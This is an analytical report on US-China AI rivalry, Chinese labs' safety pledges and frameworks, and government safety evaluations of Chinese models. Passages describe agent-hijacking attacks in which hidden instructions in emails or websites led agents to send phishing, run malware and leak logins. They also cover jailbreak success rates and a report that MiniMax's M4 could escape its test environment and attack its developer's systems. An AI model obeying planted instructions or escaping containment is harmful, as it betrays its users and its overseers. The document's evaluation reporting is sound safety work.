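A third position accepts much of both arguments. Its fullest statement is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May 2026 during Trump's state visit to Beijing. The paper describes two futures. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed the copying of its models, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese AI has spread around the world, and the Chinese Communist Party uses AI for repression and hacking.

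Anthropic agrees with Xiao that a close race is bad for safety. It would pressure companies to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Xiao wants to stop treating AI as a race, while Anthropic wants to make the race less close. The company supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks the talks' prospects are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". Amodei had made a similar case in February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that export controls and worry about racing "aren't really opposed".

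Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent brought the same reasoning to the Beijing summit. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead".

The plan needs a much larger lead than the current one. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. At the tenfold yearly growth assumed in the earlier illustration, that equals a lead of about 12 and a half months, which fits the bottom of Anthropic's range but not the top. A two-year lead would require a 100-fold advantage. Chinese labs have also stayed closer so far than their chips alone would predict, which Anthropic blames on smuggling, foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation. Feith (2026), in testimony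 to the US Senate, also said that computing power was probably the decisive factor and that Chinese chips were falling further behind.

It is less certain whether a leader would spend its extra time on safety. Anthropic did hold back its strongest model in April 2026, but a lead over China does not reduce competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which can also make them hurry.

The paper's weakest claim is that a lead would bring about negotiations, for which it gives almost no evidence. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers believe the reverse, that Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. The two official attempts at talks don't settle the question. In Geneva in 2024, the American side thought it was comfortably ahead, and the talks produced nothing. In May 2026, many Americans thought the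 gap had narrowed, and the two presidents agreed to start talking again, though Bessent credited the American lead for this.

It is also unclear when the negotiating would begin. Anthropic describes an "ongoing contest" with no finish line and hopes its lead will keep growing, so its strategy doesn't specify when the lead would be large enough. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of dogmatism. The charge is too harsh for Anthropic's discussion of chips, which includes figures, but fairer for its discussion of diplomacy. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors behind, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false.

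### The same game with two levels of risk

A simple game shows which beliefs separate these positions. Each of two governments can either race or restrain its developers. If only one races, it takes the lead and gains 20 points, while the other loses 20. Each government that races also has an independent chance *q* of causing a disaster, in which both sides lose 100 points. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

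First let *q* be 10 per cent. If the United States races alone, it gets 20 − 0.10 × 100 = 10, and China gets −20 − 10 = −30. If both race, neither gains a lead, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent, so each gets −19. Each cell gives the American result and then the Chinese one:

| *q* = 10% | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
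| **US races** | 10, −30 | −19, −19 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (10 against 0) or races (−19 against −30). The same holds for China, so both race and get −19, although each would get 0 if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a government certain of the other's restraint would still gain 10 by cheating. A deal would need inspections and a penalty larger than the gain from cheating.

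Now raise *q* to 25 per cent and change nothing else:

| *q* = 25% | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −45, −5 |
| **US races** | −5, −45 | −43.75, −43.75 |

Mutual restraint is now stable without any penalty, because a government that races alone gets −5 and so gains nothing by switching. Mutual racing is also stable, since a government that expects the other to race loses slightly less by racing too (−43.75 against −45). The outcome therefore depends on what each government expects the other to do. With these numbers, a government does better to restrain if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the other will. At *q* = 21 per cent, it would need to be about 77 per cent sure, so near the threshold a way to check what the other side is doing could decide whether it restrains.

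Mutual restraint is stable whenever the expected damage from one's own racing exceeds the value of the lead, which here means *q* × 100 is greater than 20. Vance and the Action Plan stress the value of leading, while Ding and Xiao stress the shared damage. Amodei thinks both are very large, which helps explain why he supports chip controls as well as safety rules.

China's progress strengthened the case for both racing and coordinating. When Chinese labs seemed years behind, the United States could have slowed down without losing its lead, and Chinese racing added little danger at the frontier. As Chinese labs came closer, the United States became more likely to lose its lead if it slowed down without an agreement, and an agreement became more valuable.

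The game also shows a difficulty with leading first. Suppose *q* is still 25 per cent, but the United States already has the lead and a deal would freeze it. Mutual restraint would then give China −20 instead of 0. If China thought it could overtake by racing alone, it would expect −5 and would refuse the deal unless Washington added something worth more than 15. Advanced chips are an obvious offer, but the strategy creates the lead by withholding them.

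### What moved American opinion in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the Trump administration had until then resisted limits on frontier developers, citing competition with China. In the same account, this American model led officials to say that some regulation might be wise, and Trump then issued an executive order on voluntary government review in the 30 days before a model's release. Xiao dates the order to June, along with a presidential memorandum on AI security.

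Chinese reactions to Mythos were also mixed. Another ChinaFile contributor writes that officials in Beijing asked for access and did not get it, and that worry about the country's cyber defences came with new urgency to build comparable offensive tools.

Chinese capability more plausibly influenced the decision to talk to Beijing. On 24 April a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda for the Trump-Xi summit. Geopolitechs links this to Mythos and to a growing belief in Washington that China was not far behind, and notes that Amodei had put Chinese labs six to 12 months behind Mythos. If he was right, American restrictions on access would keep such abilities from criminals for a year at most, unless Chinese developers adopted restrictions too. This reading of American motives is plausible, but it is Geopolitechs' own. Bessent did say he wanted a protocol to keep the models away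 from "non-state actors", but he also called the Chinese "substantially behind us", as Fudan University records.

The release of Kimi K3 in July had a more direct effect and pushed the two countries towards confrontation. Xiao writes that Silicon Valley was shocked at how close the model came to American models, Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had copied them, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards.

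Among developers, too, the case for binding rules came mainly from the capabilities of American models. In a June essay, Amodei cited Mythos as the main example of risks that had become "undeniable" and wrote that the measures safety advocates had settled for, including transparency laws and chip controls, were not enough. He wanted Trump's order to go further and make testing mandatory for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

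In the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. The signatories were concerned that AI would soon do AI research by itself, starting in the most advanced labs, which are American. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues judged that there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated research. China matters less to this concern than to the proposed response, because a country that slowed down alone could lose its lead. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends using the new dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

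Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese labs did not wait as well, each delay could use up a quarter to three-quarters of a four-to-eight-month lead. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

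Trump's June order had left pre-release review voluntary. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the president, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Vance had raised the same suspicion in Paris nearly two years earlier. This objection would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

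## What safety promises have Chinese labs made, and have they kept them?

Chinese developers have signed four sets of voluntary safety promises since May 2024. Only the earliest contains a promise that outsiders can easily check. Its signatories promised to publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so by the end of 2025. But in the second half of 2026, several Chinese companies began to delay or restrict models for safety reasons. In December 2026, DeepSeek, which had never promised a framework, published a summary of one.

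### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu signed there. MiniMax and 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, joined later, and the total reached 20 companies. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese developers before the summit. Some companies that did not sign may therefore have been invited.

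Signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No government or other body is responsible for enforcing these promises.

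*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published the promised framework. Eight of the 20 signatories had not, including five of the 17 non-Chinese companies. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names 12 developers, none of them Chinese.

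Zhipu had still not published one by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, stopped collecting evidence for its company rankings, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

Some companies that published frameworks later weakened them. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies had made their promises depend on what competitors do. The Chinese signatories had a worse record of publishing frameworks, but none had published a pause rule that it could later weaken.

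### The pledges made at home

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as all three Seoul signatories. The AI Industry Alliance organised the pledge with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists six promises:

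- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, including by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- strengthen data security
- secure the software and hardware that models run on
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots.

Much of this resembles the Seoul text, and Singer thinks the Chinese drafters drew on it directly. But they left out the central idea of the Seoul commitments, which is red lines and what a company must do on reaching one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese pledge contains more about data and infrastructure, plus a line on safety measures for open-source projects. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge therefore did not break a promise by having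 no framework.

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how their safety teams were organised and what data they used in safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. It could not penalise anyone who didn't answer. In July it published short summaries of 43 practices, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* judged too generic to show what individual companies were doing.

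The alliance released a revised pledge that month at WAIC in Shanghai, at a session hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions. The first five promises stayed the same. In the sixth, the alliance added a commitment to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings, but removed the references to agents and robots. A new seventh promise concerns international exchanges on safety. The five new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, so adding them did little to address the greatest risks.

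DeepSeek signed the 2024 version, but it is unclear whether it supports the revision. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. According to Concordia AI, however, the official website showed the five newcomers joining the original 17 signatories, which included DeepSeek. These accounts could both be right if the website kept the earlier names without those companies signing again.

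In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating other software. The AI Industry Alliance led the commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Soon afterwards, the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments, and the alliance began collecting good practices from cloud providers and running its own security tests on them. If the alliance publishes results by company, outsiders could learn more from those tests than from the signed commitments. CAICT has usually published its own test results without naming the systems it tested.

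### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It is the most detailed Chinese counterpart to Western companies' safety frameworks and covers seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

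The framework has two levels of threshold, the first of which is a yellow line that serves as an early warning. As a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should strengthen protections and add oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or on public release. Developers should also predict a model's capabilities before training it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

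In Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a developer assesses a model's risk by considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. For example, if a company is worried about biological weapons and wants to release a model for download, the deployment environment is any computer that can run the model, with no company filter. The threat source is someone who wants to start an outbreak but lacks the training. The enabling capability is whatever the model knows about dangerous organisms and laboratory work.

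The company could measure that capability with two of the tests the framework recommends. WMDP-Bio asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological weapons, and LAB-Bench tests skills used in biological research. If the scores reach the yellow line, the company might remove dangerous material from the training data or offer the model only through a monitored service, and then test again. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". If the company concludes that the model would lower those barriers for the attacker it imagined, it should consider withholding the model or stopping work on it.

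The yellow line is easier to apply than the red one because it relies on a test score. The red line depends on whether an untrained person could grow a pathogen with the model's help, and a high exam score doesn't prove that. Whether a model crosses the red line also depends on how the company releases it, since a website filter that stops most attackers doesn't come with a downloaded copy.

The laboratory applied its method to 18 leading models in 2025, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published an update to the test report in February. The laboratory has no authority over other developers, so the framework's influence depends on whether they adopt it.

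### What companies publish with their models

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and the company had published the result by launch day in only nine of those. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

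The record of the most capable models is hard to judge from the 3.6 per cent figure, because it covers all 857 releases from nine companies. That is an average of 95 each, so many must be small or specialised models that few people would expect to come with a test for biological weapons. Counting by company gives a higher share. A Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Either way it is a minority, and results published after launch come too late for anyone deciding whether to use a model on its first day.

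DeepSeek was late to disclose safety information about R1. Its January 2025 report contained no safety test results, but the version published in *Nature* that September has a safety section. In it, Guo and colleagues warned that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning could make such plans more practical. They rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024. They rated it higher when combined with the filter on DeepSeek's service, but people who download R1 don't get that filter.

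Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, announced a staged release of GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

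Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, reports that it solved 84.5 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking test involving known software flaws, slightly more than Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for its predecessor but below both American models, which scored more than 76. Z.ai writes that the ability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise hacking tasks, so only the speed of the improvement can have surprised the company.

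Those scores measure how well the model can help an attacker or a defender. The page doesn't include how often GLM-5.3 refuses malicious requests or what the two weeks of safety testing found. The delay gave the partners time to look for flaws before everyone had the same tool, but it was temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking.

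Other companies have since gone further in some respects. Moonshot limited Kimi's offensive hacking abilities in October, according to Concordia AI. In December, MiniMax announced its M4 model with some capabilities removed from the public version, and said it would offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions that comply with its rules. MiniMax said M4 could break published encryption schemes and could combine software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax's disclosure was unusually frank for a launch, and the company acted on its findings. This is close to what it promised by joining the Seoul commitments, although with a published framework, outsiders would have known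 beforehand which findings would lead to which restrictions.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, by which it means cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The summary refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will approve a model separately for its online service and for download, and if a model is meant for download, DeepSeek will test it without the service's filters.

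In each area of risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with other developers' models and assigns it one of three levels. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, sets out what each level requires before the weights can come out:

| Level | The model's capability in that area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the applicable safety assessments |
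| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

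A model's level depends on how it compares with competitors' models. If the best open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 80, a new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 65, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is as capable as before. This has some logic, because withholding a model does less good when people can already download a stronger one. But if several developers reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to approve, and the overall danger can rise without any company breaking its own rules.

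L3 may also rarely apply. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored less than half of what GPT-5.5 did in CAISI's hacking test, so it would have fallen well short of L3. As long as DeepSeek trails the frontier by months, the important decisions will mostly be at L2.

Outsiders will find DeepSeek's policy hard to check. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model internally. Even so, the policy is more specific than anything in the Chinese industry pledges, because it names the conditions under which DeepSeek would not release a model.

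### Why they publish so little

In its July 2026 ranking, which predates DeepSeek's policy, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− overall and DeepSeek an F. All three got an F for risk assessment. Anthropic ranked highest with a C+ overall, and two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, also got an F overall. Chinese companies are therefore not alone in disclosing little, though the three leading American labs scored well above all the Chinese companies ranked.

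Small safety teams could be one cause at a start-up, but they wouldn't explain much at Alibaba or Tencent, which can afford to hire. Alibaba has safety staff in its Qwen team and in a separate security team, yet as of June it had still not published a framework.

Chinese labs' reliance on the state explains more. Chinese law already requires developers to have their models officially assessed, and what they show the assessors need not be made public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western companies on some measures. The index's reviewers were harsher the following summer, calling it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

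Weak demand for disclosure at home is also a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Western companies now have legal reasons to publish. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, and the European Union asks for one in its code of practice. The Future of Life Institute observed that five American companies published or expanded their frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Chinese regulators have set no such deadline, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that they do. If companies publish mainly because of the law, the difference in disclosure reflects regulation more than how much Chinese developers care about safety.

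Chinese companies may also do a lot of safety work that they don't publish. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but didn't release the results. Z.ai, unlike DeepSeek and Alibaba, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and it got credit for its response to incidents and for safety research built into its products. SemiAnalysis also acknowledged that companies could have run tests in private.

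That is a fair answer to anyone who infers from the missing reports that no one did the safety work. It does not excuse Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI, because publication was part of what they promised in Seoul. Private tests can protect a company's users, but they give a foreign government, or a hospital deciding whether to download the model, no way to judge how good the tests were. DeepSeek will soon have a chance to publish the level it assigns to a model and the tests behind it, because the two-trillion-parameter model it was reportedly training in September would be a candidate for committee review under the new policy.

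## What do safety tests of Chinese models show?

DeepSeek's 2025 models were far easier to misuse than American models of about the same age. Some newer Chinese models resist attack better, but in 2026 they still helped testers develop attacks on software. Even the most cautious of those tested answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The size of the difference is harder to measure because the main American tester, in its safeguard tests, runs Chinese models without the outer filters it leaves on for American ones, and the main Chinese tester seldom names the models that did badly.

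### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 sets of tests, some public and some it built privately with universities and other agencies.

One of its two main safety results concerned agent hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks in which someone hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to turn the agent away from its user's task. In a simulated workplace, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

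When CAISI used a common technique for getting round refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The second result is more informative because it gives both rates. A 12-fold difference could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 against 5, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would need to know which. A model can also agree to a request and then produce nothing useful, so CAISI later began to measure how much relevant detail the answers contained.

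The models' ages explain little of the gap. R1-0528 came out in the same month as Opus 4 and about three months before GPT-5. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August, the same month as GPT-5, but CAISI rated the older R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model.

### Later tests by CAISI and others

CAISI's next two reports on Chinese models did not cover safeguards. The December 2025 report covered the capabilities and censorship of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the May 2026 report covered the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI examined safeguards again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 among the comparison models.

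GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and picked the most effective one for each of several situations, covering four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. None of them succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran a program that searched for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

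GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used known techniques for getting round refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing a working attack on a piece of software. Security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refused would also hinder them. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and in more detail.

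Even if a model refused all thirty requests, it could still comply with as many as about 10 per cent of requests of that kind. CAISI's biology test also measured only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is less cautious than American models, but not that it would help anyone make a weapon.

Two weeks later, in their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 got further on average than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of 32. K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two best American models did so in six and seven. Because K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate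 could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Testers agree more about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, than about any earlier Chinese model. In September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had already reported an increase of that size on ExploitBench.

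The evidence on GLM-5.3's safeguards comes from staff at Anthropic, a competitor. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Given Anthropic's commercial interest, another tester should repeat the comparison. The result, however, fits what CAISI found when it asked GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 to develop attacks. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people defend their systems.

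### China's own tests

CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in July 2025 and published the full results that November. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were DeepSeek's, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT put them into four classes:

| Risk class | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
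| High | 2 |

CAICT, a state-affiliated body in Beijing, found much the same weakness in Chinese models as the American government's CAISI did in the same year. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarises CAICT's results. People without expertise who asked for code in plain language obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced attempts to get round their safeguards, and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. CAICT warned that such models could make large, automated cyberattacks possible.

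The risk classes are less informative. CAICT counted malfunctions, such as invented facts and faulty code, as well as misuse, so a model could receive a poor rating partly for being unreliable. CAICT also withheld most of the names. Only four of the 15 models did better than "medium", so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk, but nothing similar can be inferred about DeepSeek or Zhipu. CAICT included no American models, so its results can't show whether Chinese ones are worse.

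Other Chinese researchers have tested for more serious dangers. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench, a test in which models attack several connected machines, some with real defences. The seven frontier models tested completed some simple tasks but did much worse on complex ones, and none got past a real defence such as a web firewall. The researchers concluded that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. Kimi K3's completed attack in July 2026 doesn't directly contradict their findings, because the network it attacked was undefended. However, a result from 2025 is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

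### How a risk index works

CAISI and CAICT mostly report abilities and safeguards as separate results. Concordia AI combines them in its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which published its first results in November 2025. The danger from a model's knowledge of pathogens, for example, depends on both how much it knows and whether it refuses to share it.

A simplified index, which is not Concordia AI's own formula, shows what combining the two does. Give each model a capability score *C* and a safety score *S*, both from 0 to 100, and multiply capability by the share of protection that is missing:

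$$R = C \times \left(1 - \frac{S}{100}\right)$$

A model that scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety has a risk index of 80 × (1 − 0.9) = 8. If the developer's next model is equally capable but scores only 60 for safety, its index is 80 × (1 − 0.6) = 32, four times as high. A much weaker model, with 40 for capability and 20 for safety, also gets 40 × (1 − 0.2) = 32.

In version 2.0, published in July 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold. The example shows that an index can rise that much without a matching rise in ability, and that two models with the same index can need different remedies. The developer of the first model with an index of 32 should repair its safeguards, while the second model may be too weak to matter yet. An index is therefore most useful when it is published with both scores. It also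 depends on the safety score lasting, which is doubtful for models that people can download and alter. Without safeguards, the first model in the example would have a risk index of 80, ten times its original value.

### Bare models and hosted services

A chatbot on a company's website usually combines a model trained to refuse some requests with separate filters that check users' messages and the model's replies. A downloaded model comes without the filters, so its only protection is the training to refuse.

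CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models it compared it with, and ran them on its own servers. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that it had also run DeepSeek's weights itself in 2025. It used the American models through their developers' cloud services, and whether it left their filters on depended on the test:

| Test | Chinese model | American models |
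|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2: capability | Downloaded, no added filters | Filters off |
| GLM-5.2: hijacking and harmful requests | Downloaded, no added filters | Filters on |
| Kimi K3: hacking ability | Hosted version | Filters off |

Turning the filters off for capability tests and on for safety tests makes American models look as capable as possible in the first and as safe as possible in the second. Each choice is reasonable on its own, since tests without filters show the most a model can do and tests with them show what the public can get it to do. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. DeepSeek's researchers rated R1 safer with its service's filter than without it.

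CAISI's comparison suits someone who downloads GLM-5.2, because it matches what that person would use. It is unfair to the Chinese app as a guide to choosing between two companies' apps, and it can't show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from the filters. The Kimi K3 test suggests that filters don't explain the whole gap. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the testers had to use a hosted version, and it still attempted the attacks.

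The 2025 comparison was probably least distorted on agent hijacking, because a business that builds its own agent on downloaded weights has no filters unless it adds some. But many other businesses would rent the model from a cloud company, whose protections CAISI did not test.

### Political content

CAISI also reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. It counted these separately from the 12-fold and 94 per cent figures, but listed them with the security failures as risks to users and to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

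A model's answers to political questions can depend on the language used. In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent when it was asked in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so comparing these scores with the earlier ones can't show whether Chinese models as a group had become more or less political.

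Chinese testers also look for political content, but of the kind their government objects to. CAICT writes that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. In a joint test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6 per cent of R1's visible reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". CAISI, which had also examined R1, was worried that DeepSeek's models accepted malicious instructions and repeated the party's views.

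A model that repeats the Chinese Communist Party's line on a sensitive subject does well under Chinese content rules and badly in CAISI's test. A general safety score that included political answers would therefore rank models in opposite orders under American and Chinese standards, even if the answers were the same. Propaganda may be a good reason to avoid a model, but it doesn't indicate whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

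China's content rules partly explain CAICT's emphasis, because a developer can get in trouble over a model's political answers long before the model could help with a biological weapon. CAICT's method of setting priorities, which weighs how severe and likely a harm is and how mature the technology is, explains more of it. In one report, CAICT ranks loss of control over a human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this extremely severe but unlikely soon, though it still recommends monitoring and preparing for it. The same report omits biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

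### Absolute risk or distance from the American models

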